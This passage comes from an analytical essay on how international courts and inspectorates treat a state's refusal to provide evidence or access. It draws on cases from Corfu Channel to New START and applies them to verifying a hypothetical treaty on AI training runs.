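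The experts considered it "indisputable" that coastguards would have noticed the minelaying if the weather was normal and lookouts with binoculars were on duty at three places. Britain never proved that there was a post at one of these places, Denta Point, so the court relied on the other two. It accepted that lookouts at Cape Kiephali would have seen minelayers coming from either direction, and that those at the monastery would have seen them coming from the south.

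Albania let the experts in, and Albanian officials attended the tests. The court gave great weight to the results, so Albania's cooperation helped Britain win. Albania might well have done better by turning the experts away. This is a problem for anyone designing an inspection system, because a guilty state will prefer to refuse inspection unless refusal also harms its position.

Judge Zoričić thought that the evidence against Albania amounted to suspicion and conjecture. Albania's new government had no experience of international affairs, so its odd behaviour after the explosions might have had an innocent cause. The court did not know the date of the minelaying or the weather at the time. The monastery was 2,000 metres from the nearest mine, and Cape Kiephali was several kilometres away. He argued that lookouts there might have seen ships go by, but there was no evidence that they should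 have realised what the ships were about to do.

His last point is good, but the two sets of facts support each other. Lookouts with orders to report every movement would probably have reported unknown ships that stayed for two hours, and a government that learned of the minefield only in November would probably have complained about it. That makes it likely that Albania knew, but "no room for reasonable doubt" seems to overstate the strength of the evidence.

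Albania's responsibility depended on its failure to warn ships as well as its knowledge of the mines. The court held that a state that knows of mines in its waters must warn shipping, partly out of elementary humanity and partly because no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. It then made the assumption most favourable to Albania, that the mines were laid the night before the explosions. In that case there might have been no time for a general notice to shipping. But lookouts had reported the British warships at about 1 p.m., and *Saumarez* hit a mine at about 2:53 p.m., so Albania had almost two hours to warn them. Albania gave no warning, and by 11 votes to 5 the court held it responsible for the explosions and the deaths.

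Albania was liable for failing to warn, which Britain could prove without knowing who laid the mines. Drafters of an AI treaty could create a similar duty by requiring states to report or stop any banned training run they know about. Grid records and building permits might show that a government knew about a data centre, but they would not show that it knew what the chips were doing. Zoričić found much the same gap in the evidence about the lookouts.

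### The naval orders Britain kept secret

Albania made its own claim, arguing that the passage of 22 October was not innocent, partly because the British ships had orders to observe Albania's coastal defences. There was some evidence for this. The day after the explosions, the commander of *Volage* reported that he had made the most of his opportunities to study the defences at close range, and he referred to a document called XCU. The court asked Britain to produce the XCU documents, which were naval orders. Britain's representative refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and British witnesses would not answer questions about them.

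The court made its request under Article 49 of its Statute, the treaty that sets out its powers. Article 49 allows the court to call on the parties for documents or explanations, even before the hearings begin, and requires it to take formal note of any refusal. It attaches no penalty to a refusal and does not say what the court may conclude from one, which makes it a weak form of the permitted-evidence rule.

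The court acknowledged that it could not know what the ships' orders contained, but it would not draw any conclusion from Britain's refusal to produce them that differed from what the events suggested. Britain's representative had said that the orders dealt only with what to do if the ships were fired on from the coast. The commander of *Volage* said they contained information about positions from which Albania might fire, but the court did not think this proved that the ships had orders to spy. It also noted that none of the four ships reacted with force when two of them struck mines. It accepted that the crews had reason to study the coast after the explosions because they might come under fire. By 14 votes to 2, the court found that the passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

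The court counted Albania's silence about the minefield against it but did not do the same with Britain's silence about its orders, and the two decisions are hard to reconcile. The court even took account of Britain's own description of documents that Albania could not check.

Two facts help justify the difference. The court had good evidence of how the ships had behaved, whatever their orders were, but no direct evidence of what Albania knew. Navies also keep operational orders secret even when they are not incriminating, so secrecy was a plausible explanation for the refusal. But nearly every company or army that closes a data centre to inspectors could plead secrecy too. If judges accept the plea without testing it, a refusal will almost never count as evidence. A treaty could let the judges, or an expert whom both sides trust, read the documents in confidence and report only whether they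 are relevant to the charge.

### Collecting the evidence without permission

Britain had found the minefield without Albania's consent. After the explosions, Britain announced that it would sweep the channel, and Albania refused to consent to any sweep inside its territorial waters. On 11 November, a day before the operation, Albania proposed a joint commission to decide where the shipping channel ran. Britain carried out the sweep anyway, with an aircraft carrier and cruisers standing by.

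The International Court of Justice did not include Albania's refusal of consent to minesweeping among the facts from which it inferred that Albania knew about the minelaying. This was sensible, since Albania had no duty to admit foreign minesweepers, and a state may want to keep a hostile navy out for many reasons.

Britain argued that it had to secure the mines quickly, before Albania or whoever had laid them could remove them. It presented the operation as a new kind of lawful intervention, meant to preserve evidence for an international tribunal. It also called the operation self-help, meaning action a state takes to protect its rights without waiting for a court. The judges unanimously rejected both arguments. They said that only powerful states could in practice use a right to enter another country for evidence, and that such a right could easily corrupt international justice. The court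 treated Albania's failure to do its duty after the explosions, and its slow replies, as extenuating circumstances for Britain, but they did not make the operation lawful.

Britain's only penalty was a declaration that it had violated Albania's sovereignty, which was all Albania had asked for by the end. The court also used the mines that the minesweepers had found, which established the minefield's type, position and recent date. Britain would have had a very weak case without this evidence.

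The ruling suggests that states could not lawfully send agents into a data centre even if its host had refused an inspection. Breaking into its servers remotely to copy the logs would probably be unlawful too. The court's use of the mines as evidence gives states an incentive to do it anyway, since they might benefit from what they find and face only a declaration that they acted unlawfully. A fast procedure for preserving evidence would reduce that incentive. Britain acted within about three weeks because it feared that the mines would disappear, and an operator can delete a model or its training logs much faster than anyone can clear a minefield.

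### Redacted minutes in Bosnia v. Serbia

In 2007, when it decided Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the court had another chance to say what it could infer from withheld documents. Bosnia wanted the full records of the Supreme Defence Council, which had directed the Yugoslav army during the Bosnian war. Serbia had supplied them to the UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, but the public versions had passages blacked out for national security reasons. Bosnia asked the court to call for complete copies under Article 49, and argued that the court should hold a refusal against Serbia.

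The court declined to ask for the complete documents, observing that Bosnia already had much other evidence, especially from the tribunal's public records. Serbia therefore never refused a request from the court, so the court had no refusal to note. The judgment recorded Bosnia's suggestion that the court was free to draw its own conclusions, but did not identify any the court had drawn.

The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented. He thought the blacked-out passages could reasonably have been expected to help answer the central questions of whether there was genocidal intent and whether Serbia was responsible for the killings. His criticism is serious, because plenty of evidence about the massacres is little help to an accuser who lacks evidence of what the government in Belgrade knew and ordered. A rule on adverse inference is of limited use if the tribunal can avoid applying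 it by not asking for documents. An AI treaty could require the tribunal to ask for them whenever the accuser identifies specific records that bear on a central issue.

The court relied on Corfu Channel to hold that charges of exceptional gravity require fully conclusive evidence. It found that the massacre at Srebrenica was genocide, but that Serbia had neither committed it nor been complicit in it. But it also found that Serbia had broken its duties to prevent the genocide and to punish those responsible. As in Corfu Channel, the accusing state failed to prove that the other state took part in the wrong, but did prove that it had failed to act when it had a duty to.

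### Refused access in The Gambia v. Myanmar

The Gambia's case against Myanmar concerned the army's attacks on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in 2016 and 2017. Myanmar had kept UN investigators out, so they had to rely heavily on refugees abroad. The Gambia argued that the court should not dismiss the investigators' reports merely because Myanmar had refused to cooperate, according to Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026). Myanmar replied that a report does not deserve weight just because the UN wrote it, and that the court should examine the reports' sources, methods and quality, and the investigators' access. The first three tests are fair, but the access test would let a state weaken the evidence against it by closing its borders to investigators.

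At the January hearings, The Gambia also accused Myanmar of destroying evidence to hide the scale of the killings (The Standard, *Gambia accuses Myanmar of hiding genocide evidence*, 2026).

On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time it had condemned a state for this crime, according to AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). The judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), addresses "Myanmar's non-co-operation" in four paragraphs at the end of its discussion of proof. The court's headings for the factors relevant to genocidal intent cover the general context, the selective targeting of the Rohingya, acts such as sexual violence and attacks on children, and the scale and systematic nature of the violence, but not non-co-operation. This arrangement suggests that the court saw refused access mainly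 as an evidence problem and based its finding of intent on what the army did.

The court made findings about the killings even though investigators had been kept out. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* reports that the UN mission had estimated 10,000 deaths, and that the court accepted that the evidence supported at least that many.

The standard of proof remained very demanding. The court had to be "fully convinced", and genocidal intent had to be the only reasonable inference from the evidence. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, points out that the judges agreed on this test but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. Six of the 15 dissented because they thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation of the army's conduct. An accuser in the data centre case would face the same difficulty, because one reasonable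 alternative, such as military secrecy, defeats the charge under this test.

The judges were less divided on some of the duties that the accuser could check without proving intent. They split 9 to 6 on both genocide and the failure to prevent it. They found by 11 to 4 that Myanmar had failed to punish those responsible, and by 14 to 1 that it had not passed the laws the Genocide Convention requires.

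The court had also ordered Myanmar in January 2020 to preserve evidence related to the alleged genocide. Such orders are binding, so destroying the evidence would be a violation even if no genocide had taken place. An AI treaty could give its tribunal the same power. The tribunal could then order a state to preserve evidence on the day it turns inspectors away, before anyone has to decide what the refusal proves.

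## Can one refusal be both a breach and evidence?

The ICJ's Statute lets the court take note of a refusal and leaves the consequences to the judges. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg and the World Trade Organization have stronger rules, which oblige governments to hand over evidence and allow judges to draw conclusions if a government does not. The Strasbourg court has treated the same refusal as both a violation and evidence that a state was behind a murder. At the WTO, however, Canada broke its duty to provide information and suffered no legal consequence.

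### The two rules in Strasbourg

The Strasbourg court hears complaints that governments have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. It often needs files that only the accused government holds, such as the police investigation into a death. Under Article 38, governments "shall furnish all necessary facilities" for the court's examination of a case. In practice this mostly means sending documents. Once the court makes a request, the government must send complete documents on time and account for anything missing.

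Under Rule 44C of the court's rules of procedure, the court may draw whatever inferences it considers appropriate if a party does not provide evidence that the court asked for, or otherwise fails to take part effectively. Under the same rule, a government's failure to take part is not in itself a reason to stop examining the case.

Under the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Janowiec and Others v. Russia* (2013), if a government withholds material without a satisfactory explanation, the court may infer that the applicant's allegations are well founded and may also find a breach of Article 38. A good explanation can therefore protect the government from both. Secrecy is sometimes a good enough explanation, but the judges check that there are "reasonable and solid grounds" for it, and they expect a government with real security concerns to black out the sensitive passages or supply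 a summary. When Britain withheld naval orders in *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ asked much less of it.

### A breach although the main claims failed

*Janowiec* concerned the Katyn massacre of 1940, in which the Soviet secret police killed several thousand Polish prisoners of war. Russian prosecutors closed an investigation into the massacre in September 2004, and the authorities classified that decision as top secret. Relatives of the dead complained that the investigation had been inadequate and that Russia's treatment of them had been inhuman. The court repeatedly asked Russia for a copy of the decision, and Russia refused each time.

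The relatives lost both of their main claims. A majority held that the court could not rule on the complaint about the investigation, because Russia had ratified the Convention only in 1998, 58 years after the killings. The complaint of inhuman treatment failed because the court's case law mainly protects families left uncertain for a long time about a missing person's fate, and by 1998 there was no doubt that these prisoners were dead. Russia said the secret decision contained nothing about what happened to the prisoners, and neither ruling seems to have depended on it.

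The court nevertheless found unanimously that Russia had breached Article 38, according to the press release *The Court delivers its Grand Chamber judgment in the Janowiec and Others* (2013). Russia had argued that the duty to cooperate was "derivative", so there was nothing to enforce if the court could not examine the main complaint. The judges replied that the duty applies whatever the outcome of the case, even if the refusal had no appreciable effect on it. They were concerned that refusals could discourage people from bringing complaints.

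Some judges had sided with Russia on this point when they dissented from the European Court of Human Rights' first judgment in the case. They suggested that no separate issue arose once the complaint about the investigation had fallen away. They also pointed out that the relatives' Russian lawyers had been able to read the secret decision, and that Russian courts had examined it. These are fair reasons to think that the refusal did little harm. But a government has to decide whether to send a document long before anyone knows how the case will end. If it could escape the duty whenever the main claim later failed, it would have an incentive to withhold whatever might make the claim succeed.

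The same reasoning applies to a treaty on AI training. A tribunal might conclude that a suspected training run was too small to be illegal, or that it took place before the treaty came into force. Under a rule like Article 38, the tribunal could still find that the state had wrongly withheld the logs from it.

### Withheld files and the Litvinenko murder

Aleksandr Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer who had fled to Britain, died in London in November 2006 after drinking tea laced with polonium-210, a rare radioactive poison. British police found traces of it in hotel rooms and aircraft seats used by two Russian visitors, Andrey Lugovoy and Dmitriy Kovtun. Russia refused to extradite Lugovoy. A British public inquiry concluded that the two men had poisoned Litvinenko and found a "strong probability" that Russia's security service had directed them.

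In *Case of Carter v. Russia* (2021), brought by Litvinenko's widow, the European Court of Human Rights asked Russia for the file of its own investigation into his death. Russia replied that the investigation was still under way and that its code of criminal procedure restricted disclosure. The court then asked only for the documents Russia had relied on in its arguments, such as a forensic study of the polonium and Lugovoy's statements. Russia cited the same code and refused again. By then it no longer claimed that the investigation was open, and British officials had already seen many of the papers. The court found that Russia had breached Article 38.

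On the merits, the missing file counted against Russia. The Convention requires states to investigate killings effectively. Russia said it had searched Lugovoy's home and checked its polonium stocks, but it produced no documents to support this, so the court held that it had not shown an effective investigation.

The harder question was whether Lugovoy and Kovtun had acted for the Russian state. According to the evidence from Britain, the polonium must have come from a state-controlled reactor, neither man had a personal reason to kill Litvinenko, and they had made three separate attempts. The court found that this established a strong prima facie case, meaning one that succeeds unless the other side answers it. A rogue operation was still possible in theory, but Russia held nearly all the information that could support that explanation, so the court shifted the burden of proof to Russia.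 Russia made no serious attempt to answer. The judges therefore drew adverse inferences from its withholding of the documents and held the state responsible for the murder.

Strasbourg Observers (2021), a blog about the court, seems right that Russia's failure to cooperate, and the inferences drawn from it, finally settled the question of state responsibility. The British inquiry had found a strong probability, but the Strasbourg court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The shifted burden and the withheld file closed that gap, which was already fairly small because police had found the teapot. The court says in its judgment that it does not find a violation when the circumstances of a death remain "a matter of speculation and assumption". Under this approach, an inspectorate whose only evidence was a locked gate and a jump in power use would probably lose.

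Irish Legal News' *ECtHR* reported that the court was unanimous on Article 38 but split 6 to 1 on the right to life. Dmitry Dedov, the Russian judge, thus accepted that his country had wrongly withheld the file but not that it was responsible for the murder. He argued that the two suspects had left state service more than a decade earlier, and that the court had no basis for shifting the burden of proof without a prima facie case. Some of his alternative theories are far-fetched, including one in which unknown people followed the suspects from hotel to hotel and planted polonium.

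Dedov also argued that Russia could not investigate properly because Britain would not share its samples and files. This is a better point, but Russia's secrecy weakened it. Russia had not shown the court its requests to Britain, so the judges could not tell whether it had needed the British material. A state that withholds its records may therefore also lose the evidence for its best excuse. Russia also made its requests only after its investigators had cleared both men.

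### Russia's absence in 2025

Russia had stopped taking part in the European Court of Human Rights' proceedings by July 2025, when the court decided *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), a much larger case about the war in Ukraine and the shooting down of flight MH17. The Registry's summary of the judgment records a breach of Article 38. It describes Russia's failure to cooperate as "deplorable" and as inevitably affecting the court's examination of the case.

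The court considered evidence including reports by a UN commission of inquiry and by expert missions from the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, rather than simply accepting everything Ukraine and the Netherlands alleged. On the merits, it found that Russia had violated the right to life by shooting down MH17, and had systematically carried out killings, torture and forced labour in occupied parts of Ukraine. It also found that Russia had transferred Ukrainian children to its own territory.

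The court also drew inferences from the limited access independent monitors had to the events. Limited access is closer to a refused AI inspection than a missing file is, because the monitors wanted to see places for themselves. The ICJ seems to have given refused access a smaller role in its ruling on Myanmar.

In the MH17 part of the case, refusing to help investigators was also a violation on the merits, because the right to life includes a duty to investigate deaths. Russia had refused the international investigation team's requests for legal assistance and had supplied inaccurate and fabricated information. The court found that this materially affected the team's ability to establish the role of the Russian armed forces and senior politicians. Russia had therefore broken its duty to cooperate with investigators as well as its duty to cooperate with the court. An AI treaty would probably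 need both duties, since a state might turn inspectors away and later refuse to show the tribunal its logs.

### Canada's unanswered questions

In the WTO case about Canadian aircraft exports, the judges could both enforce a duty to disclose and draw inferences from a refusal, but they used neither power to much effect. Brazil's appeal concerned the terms of a deal to finance an airline called ASA. Brazil regarded the deal as an illegal subsidy. Canada withheld the terms from Brazil and then from the panel, the WTO's equivalent of a trial court.

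In *Canada – Aircraft* (1999), the WTO's Appellate Body held that members have a legal duty to answer a panel's requests for information. Article 13.1 of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding says that a member "should respond promptly and fully" to such requests. The Appellate Body read "should" as an obligation here, though the word often expresses only a preference, because otherwise any government could stop a panel from finding the facts, and the panel's right to seek information would be meaningless.

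One of Canada's two excuses was that it did not have to answer until Brazil had made out a prima facie case. The Appellate Body replied that a panel may need the information to decide whether there is such a case, and that a government cannot decide that question for itself. An AI inspectorate would need the same ruling, because it could not reasonably be expected to prove that a banned training run had occurred without first seeing any logs.

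Canada's other excuse was that the panel's procedures did not adequately protect commercial secrets. This excuse was weak because Canada had proposed those procedures, the panel had adopted them with one change, and Canada later asked the Appellate Body to use them too.

The Appellate Body also held that panels may draw adverse inferences from a refusal. It cited Corfu Channel, among other cases, and described inference as an ordinary part of finding facts. The accuser need not establish a prima facie case first, but the facts must rationally support the conclusion.

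Nevertheless, no one drew an inference against Canada. The panel thought there was too little evidence that the financing gave the airline a benefit, which is part of the definition of a subsidy. Brazil had not tried to show that the terms were better than those on the market. It did have a promising argument that the lease ran for 16.5 years, while an international arrangement on export credits set a maximum of ten, but it first raised this on appeal, which was too late.

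The Appellate Body said that if it had been deciding the question afresh, it "might well have concluded" that the missing information was damaging to Canada. But it was reviewing the panel for legal error or abuse of discretion, and found neither. It left the claim unproven and said that Brazil could start another case.

Canada thus broke its duty to provide information and still benefited from the missing evidence. The judges in Strasbourg would at least have recorded the refusal as a separate violation. The Appellate Body warned that such refusals could undermine the whole system of settling disputes. It urged panels to remind governments during a case that a refusal may lead to an inference against them. Such a reminder is easy to give, and it would make a later inference fairer because the government would have known the risk when it refused.

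### Writing the inference into the treaty

Another part of WTO law leaves panels less freedom to ignore a refusal. Annex V of the WTO's subsidies agreement applies when a country claims that another country's subsidies have seriously harmed its trade. It obliges every member to cooperate in gathering evidence, normally within 60 days. If a government does not cooperate, the accuser may present its case using the evidence it has and the facts of the non-cooperation. The panel may fill gaps with the best information available from elsewhere. It also "should draw adverse inferences" from non-cooperation by any party, including the accuser.

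If "should" has the same force here as in Article 13.1, a panel would need a good reason not to draw an inference. But Annex V does not create a presumption that the accused government broke the rules, and it does not specify how much the panel should infer.

Annex V guards against unreasonable requests. An official appointed to help gather the evidence advises the panel on whether the questions were reasonable and whether the parties made a proper effort to answer them. The panel must consider this advice before it draws an adverse inference. An AI treaty could give this job to a technical expert, who would know if a request for a month of power records was routine or if a request for model weights went further than the inspectors needed.

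Under another rule, if information is missing because a party unreasonably failed to cooperate, the panel should not ordinarily ask for more information that would support that party's position. This would stop a state from refusing to hand over its chip logs for months and then offering a favorable set at the hearing. But it would also give a state that has already refused less reason to change its mind. A reasonable compromise might be to accept late logs only if inspectors can check them against something the state could not have altered, such as the grid company's meter readings.

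The trade agreement between the United Kingdom and New Zealand, published by the UK government, contains almost the same sentence on adverse inferences as the WTO rules, and requires the panel to consider how reasonable the questions were. But such rules work only if the evidence-gathering procedure takes place. The WTO's *Procedures under Annex V to the SCM Agreement* (2017) describes a dispute in which there was no such procedure, and the European Union had to raise its absence on appeal. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by applying the rule to any valid request from the inspectorate.

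### Is this punishing one act twice?

A state could object that treating its refusal as both a breach and evidence punishes it twice. In the Litvinenko case, Russia's refusal to send the file was a violation in itself and then helped to establish two more.

The usual reply is that the findings are about different questions. The Article 38 finding was about whether Russia failed to send the court a file it owed, while the right to life finding was mainly about whether Russia was responsible for Litvinenko's death. Similarly, a trader who burns his accounts the night before a tax inspection has broken the law on keeping records, and the tax tribunal may also reasonably wonder what was in them. The Appellate Body made a related point in *Canada – Aircraft*, saying that an adverse inference is only a conclusion the facts support, not a penalty for withholding information.

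The compensation in the Litvinenko case is consistent with this reply. The court awarded his widow a single sum of €100,000 for non-financial harm, without allocating any of it to the breach of Article 38, and refused to award punitive damages.

However, the reply works only if the judges are drawing an inference from the evidence. If a tribunal finds that a state carried out a banned training run because the tribunal wants to deter refusals, and not because the evidence supports the finding, it is penalizing the refusal a second time. One test is whether the judges would have drawn the same conclusion from an equally suspicious refusal that broke no rule. A tribunal can also make the opposite mistake by setting a very high fine for the refusal because it suspects a banned run, and later fining the state for the run as well.

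A less obvious risk is counting the same evidence twice, which the Litvinenko judgment comes close to doing. The missing file helped persuade the court that Russia had not investigated properly. In deciding state responsibility, the court gave particular weight to the poor investigation and also drew an inference from the missing file. The file therefore supported the case against Russia both directly and through the finding about the investigation. This probably did not change the result, since there was other evidence that the investigation was poor, as well as extensive polonium evidence.

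Counting the same refusal more than once could easily change the result in a weaker case. If a state keeps inspectors out of a data centre, the inspectorate might report that the state obstructed a visit, failed to account for its chips and provided no verified logs. All three findings could come from that one refusal, so the judges should count it once.

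## How much does a refusal prove?

Judges who count a refusal only once still have to decide how much weight it deserves. A refusal is evidence of a banned training run only to the extent that guilty operators refuse inspection more often than innocent ones. If both refused equally often, the inspectorate could learn nothing from a refusal about how an operator was using its chips.

### A worked example

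Suppose inspectors ask to visit 1,000 data centres, and 100 of them have carried out a banned training run. Before anyone answers, the probability that a particular site is guilty is 10 percent, which statisticians call the prior. Suppose 80 percent of guilty operators refuse, but only 10 percent of innocent ones do. The inspectors then receive 80 refusals from guilty operators and 90 from innocent ones, so the probability that a refusing site is guilty is 80 out of 170, or about 47 percent.

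If 40 percent of innocent operators refuse, guilty operators still account for 80 refusals, but innocent ones now account for 360. The probability that an operator who refuses is guilty is then 80 out of 440, or about 18 percent.

The probability of guilt before the operator refused matters just as much. Thermal images and chip purchase records might already have raised it to 50 percent.

| Probability of guilt before the refusal | After it, if 10% of the innocent refuse | After it, if 40% of the innocent refuse |
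|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 18% |
| 50% | 89% | 67% |

Multiplying the odds of guilt by the ratio of the two refusal rates gives the same results more quickly. If 80 percent of the guilty and 10 percent of the innocent refuse, the ratio is 8, so odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9. If 40 percent of the innocent refuse instead, the ratio is only 2.

With a 10 percent prior, the refusal does not prove guilt even on the balance of probabilities, though the higher of the two results, 47 percent, comes close. With a 50 percent prior, it meets that standard in both cases. Courts avoid putting a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but 95 percent is a common suggestion, and none of the four results reaches it. To reach 95 percent from a 50 percent prior, guilty operators would have to refuse 19 times as often as innocent ones. If 80 percent of the guilty refuse, at most about 4 percent of the innocent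 could refuse. With a 10 percent prior, that limit falls below half a percent.

This is a serious problem for the deemed-breach rule. In the example with 440 refusals, the law would treat every refusing site as having trained a banned model, when 360 of them had not. A finding that the operators refused inspection would be correct in all 440 cases. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests in a footnote that a treaty could either presume a substantive violation from a refusal or define the refusal as a procedural one. On these numbers, the second option is better unless there is good evidence of a breach from another source.

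That other evidence has to be independent of the reasons for refusing. An army's AI centre may draw a lot of power and also have strong reasons to keep foreigners out. Innocent sites that look suspicious may therefore refuse more often than innocent sites in general, and the judges should use the higher rate. Repeated refusals may not be independent either. If each of two refusals multiplied the odds by 8, together they would raise the probability of a breach from 10 percent to 88 percent. But if the operator refused both times to protect the same military secret, the second refusal adds almost no evidence.

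### Why an innocent operator might refuse

An AI developer's most valuable secret is usually its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company then met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, so none could reliably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees from stealing the weights. Such a company might well be nervous about admitting inspectors to its server halls, particularly if a rival government had chosen some of them.

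Developers may also refuse inspection to protect trade secrets in their algorithms and training code, and states may refuse to protect military or intelligence work on the same chips. Users' privacy is another reason to refuse. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the data that inspectors want to check could include people's medical records or classified intelligence. Some AI companies offer customers "zero data retention", so an operator that fails to produce usage logs may have promised not to keep them.

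Researchers who want inspections to work compiled most of these reasons, and Scher and colleagues took them seriously enough to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets in their draft treaty. But the reasons don't show what operators did when inspectors arrived, and nobody has the data to say whether 10 percent or 40 percent of innocent operators would refuse.

How much a refusal proves probably depends on what the inspectors ask for. An innocent operator could reasonably refuse to hand over a copy of the weights for fear of theft, but that fear would hardly justify withholding an electricity meter reading. Inspectors who start with the least sensitive request will learn more from a refusal, because fewer innocent operators would have a reason to turn it down.

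### A reactor in Syria

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria that it said was a secret nuclear reactor. Syria denied any undeclared nuclear work. Davenport's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026) recounts that Bashar al-Assad's government obstructed the IAEA's investigation from 2008 and later cleared the site.

According to an IAEA (2025) report, the agency concluded in May 2011, from the information it had, that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board of Governors then found Syria in non-compliance. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) describes two grounds for that finding, the undeclared construction and Syria's failure to provide required information. The Board therefore had a strong case about the building even without counting Syria's failure to provide information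 as evidence.

In 2024, its last year in power, Assad's government allowed some sampling at three places that the agency suspected were linked to the site, SpaceWar reported. Samples from one contained many particles of processed uranium, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). Syria's new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, agreed to unrestricted access in June 2025. In July 2026, his government told the agency about a storage site it had not known of.

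Zappei (2026), in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*, reported that inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods. Excavation at Dair Alzour also uncovered cooling infrastructure of the kind a reactor needs. The agency could now establish that the old government had failed to declare a reactor under construction, a fuel plant and a fuel store. On 9 September 2026 the Board resolved by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*).

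Assad's government had been hiding a breach, but its refusals were a poor guide to what was at any one place. One of the three linked locations had been a temporary store for construction material, according to Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). An inspector who inferred from Syria's obstruction that every suspected place held uranium would probably have been wrong about that store, though right about the programme.

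The truth could still come out so late only because so much of the evidence was durable. *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) reports that the IAEA's Director General thought it "very possible" that Assad's officials had set off explosions to hinder an investigation, but buried pipework and tonnes of uranium survived. A deleted AI model would leave much less for inspectors to find 18 years later.

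### Empty tunnels in North Korea

Suspicions about Kumchang-ri, a site about 40 kilometres from North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon, also looked well founded. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* explains that satellites had photographed tunnels and pipelines, and that the military crew that built Yongbyon was working at the site. The amount of excavated soil suggested a space big enough for a reactor, and nearby dams could have supplied cooling water. In October 1998 a South Korean opposition politician claimed that the site would eventually help North Korea make eight to ten nuclear weapons a year, according to FAS's *Kumchangni*.

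The United States asked for access to a suspected nuclear site in North Korea, but its negotiators left Pyongyang in November without acceptable terms (Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site*). North Korea told American officials that the tunnels there were for storing food, and the Arms Control Association reported that it also described their purpose as national security. North Korea wanted $300 million for a visit. The two governments reached an agreement in March 1999, and North Korea later received 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million.

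In May 1999 a team of 14 Americans spent three days at the site. The US government's account, published in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), says the team crossed the underground areas several times by routes of its own choosing and saw no attempt to conceal any part of them. Almost all the tunnels were bare rock, and there was no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The US experts concluded that the site held no reactor or reprocessing plant, and that its layout was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor. *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reports that a second team found the tunnels still empty a year later.

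Some doubt remains about what North Korea had planned. The US experts thought the site could house a nuclear facility after substantial modification, and North Korea might have dropped such a plan once the Americans took an interest. But an accusation that Kumchang-ri already contained a reactor would have been false, despite a good deal of circumstantial evidence and North Korea's refusal to allow an inspection.

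North Korea's price suggests another innocent reason to refuse: a state may want to be paid for access. A government with an empty tunnel loses nothing by showing it, so it may hold out for payment more confidently than a guilty one. A state with an ordinary data centre could likewise keep inspectors waiting in the hope of chips or sanctions relief.

### Why these cases give no base rate

Counting Iraq's obstruction of inspectors in the 1990s, one of these cases involved a hidden programme and two were false alarms. This does not show that a third of refusals hide a breach.

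The truth emerged in each case because of an unusual event. Syria's government fell, North Korea accepted food, and the United States invaded Iraq. Outsiders still don't know what was hidden, if anything, in cases where no such event occurred, such as the waste sites North Korea closed to inspectors in 1993 or Iran's enriched uranium. Those cases could completely change the proportion of refusals that hid a breach. Inspectors also choose places that already look suspicious, so we could infer little about an ordinary data centre even from a complete list of refusals.

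A list of refusals also leaves out everyone who let the inspectors in. To calculate the refusal rates in the worked example, researchers would need to know how many innocent and how many guilty operators received a request, and how many of each agreed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members may demand a challenge inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that no member has ever demanded one, so these inspections have produced no data for such a calculation.

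Judges will have to estimate how often innocent and guilty parties refuse inspection, and it is sensible to try more than one estimate. If the accused is probably guilty assuming that 10 percent of innocent parties refuse, but probably innocent assuming that 40 percent do, the finding depends on a guess, and the judges should look for more evidence.

### Russia's warheads

The United States faced this problem when Russia stopped inspections under New START, a 2010 treaty that limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads. Both countries had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 the United States asked to resume them, and Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt. According to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), Russia complained that American travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors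 out of the United States.

In January 2023 the US State Department found that Russia had broken the New START treaty by refusing inspections and by failing to meet in the commission that handles disputes. It rejected Russia's claim that it was exempt because the treaty's exemption clause covered particular conditions at particular facilities, and Russia had not named any.

The State Department was much more careful about the warheads. Russia had declared 1,549 in September 2022, one below the limit. The department could not determine that Russia had stayed within the limit throughout 2022, but it thought Russia was probably below it at the end of the year. The Arms Control Association called this a concern, not a determination of non-compliance. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that any excess earlier in the year was not militarily significant.

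The department took the same approach two years later, after Russia claimed to suspend the treaty and stopped sending data as well. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) states with high confidence that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024, but says it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year.

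The refusal mattered because inspectors used to pick a missile and count its warheads, which satellites cannot do on their own. But the United States evidently had enough other information to rule out a large excess of warheads, so only a small one could have gone undetected without inspections. Washington also had diplomatic reasons for restraint, since it wanted to keep the treaty alive, but its conclusions fitted the evidence.

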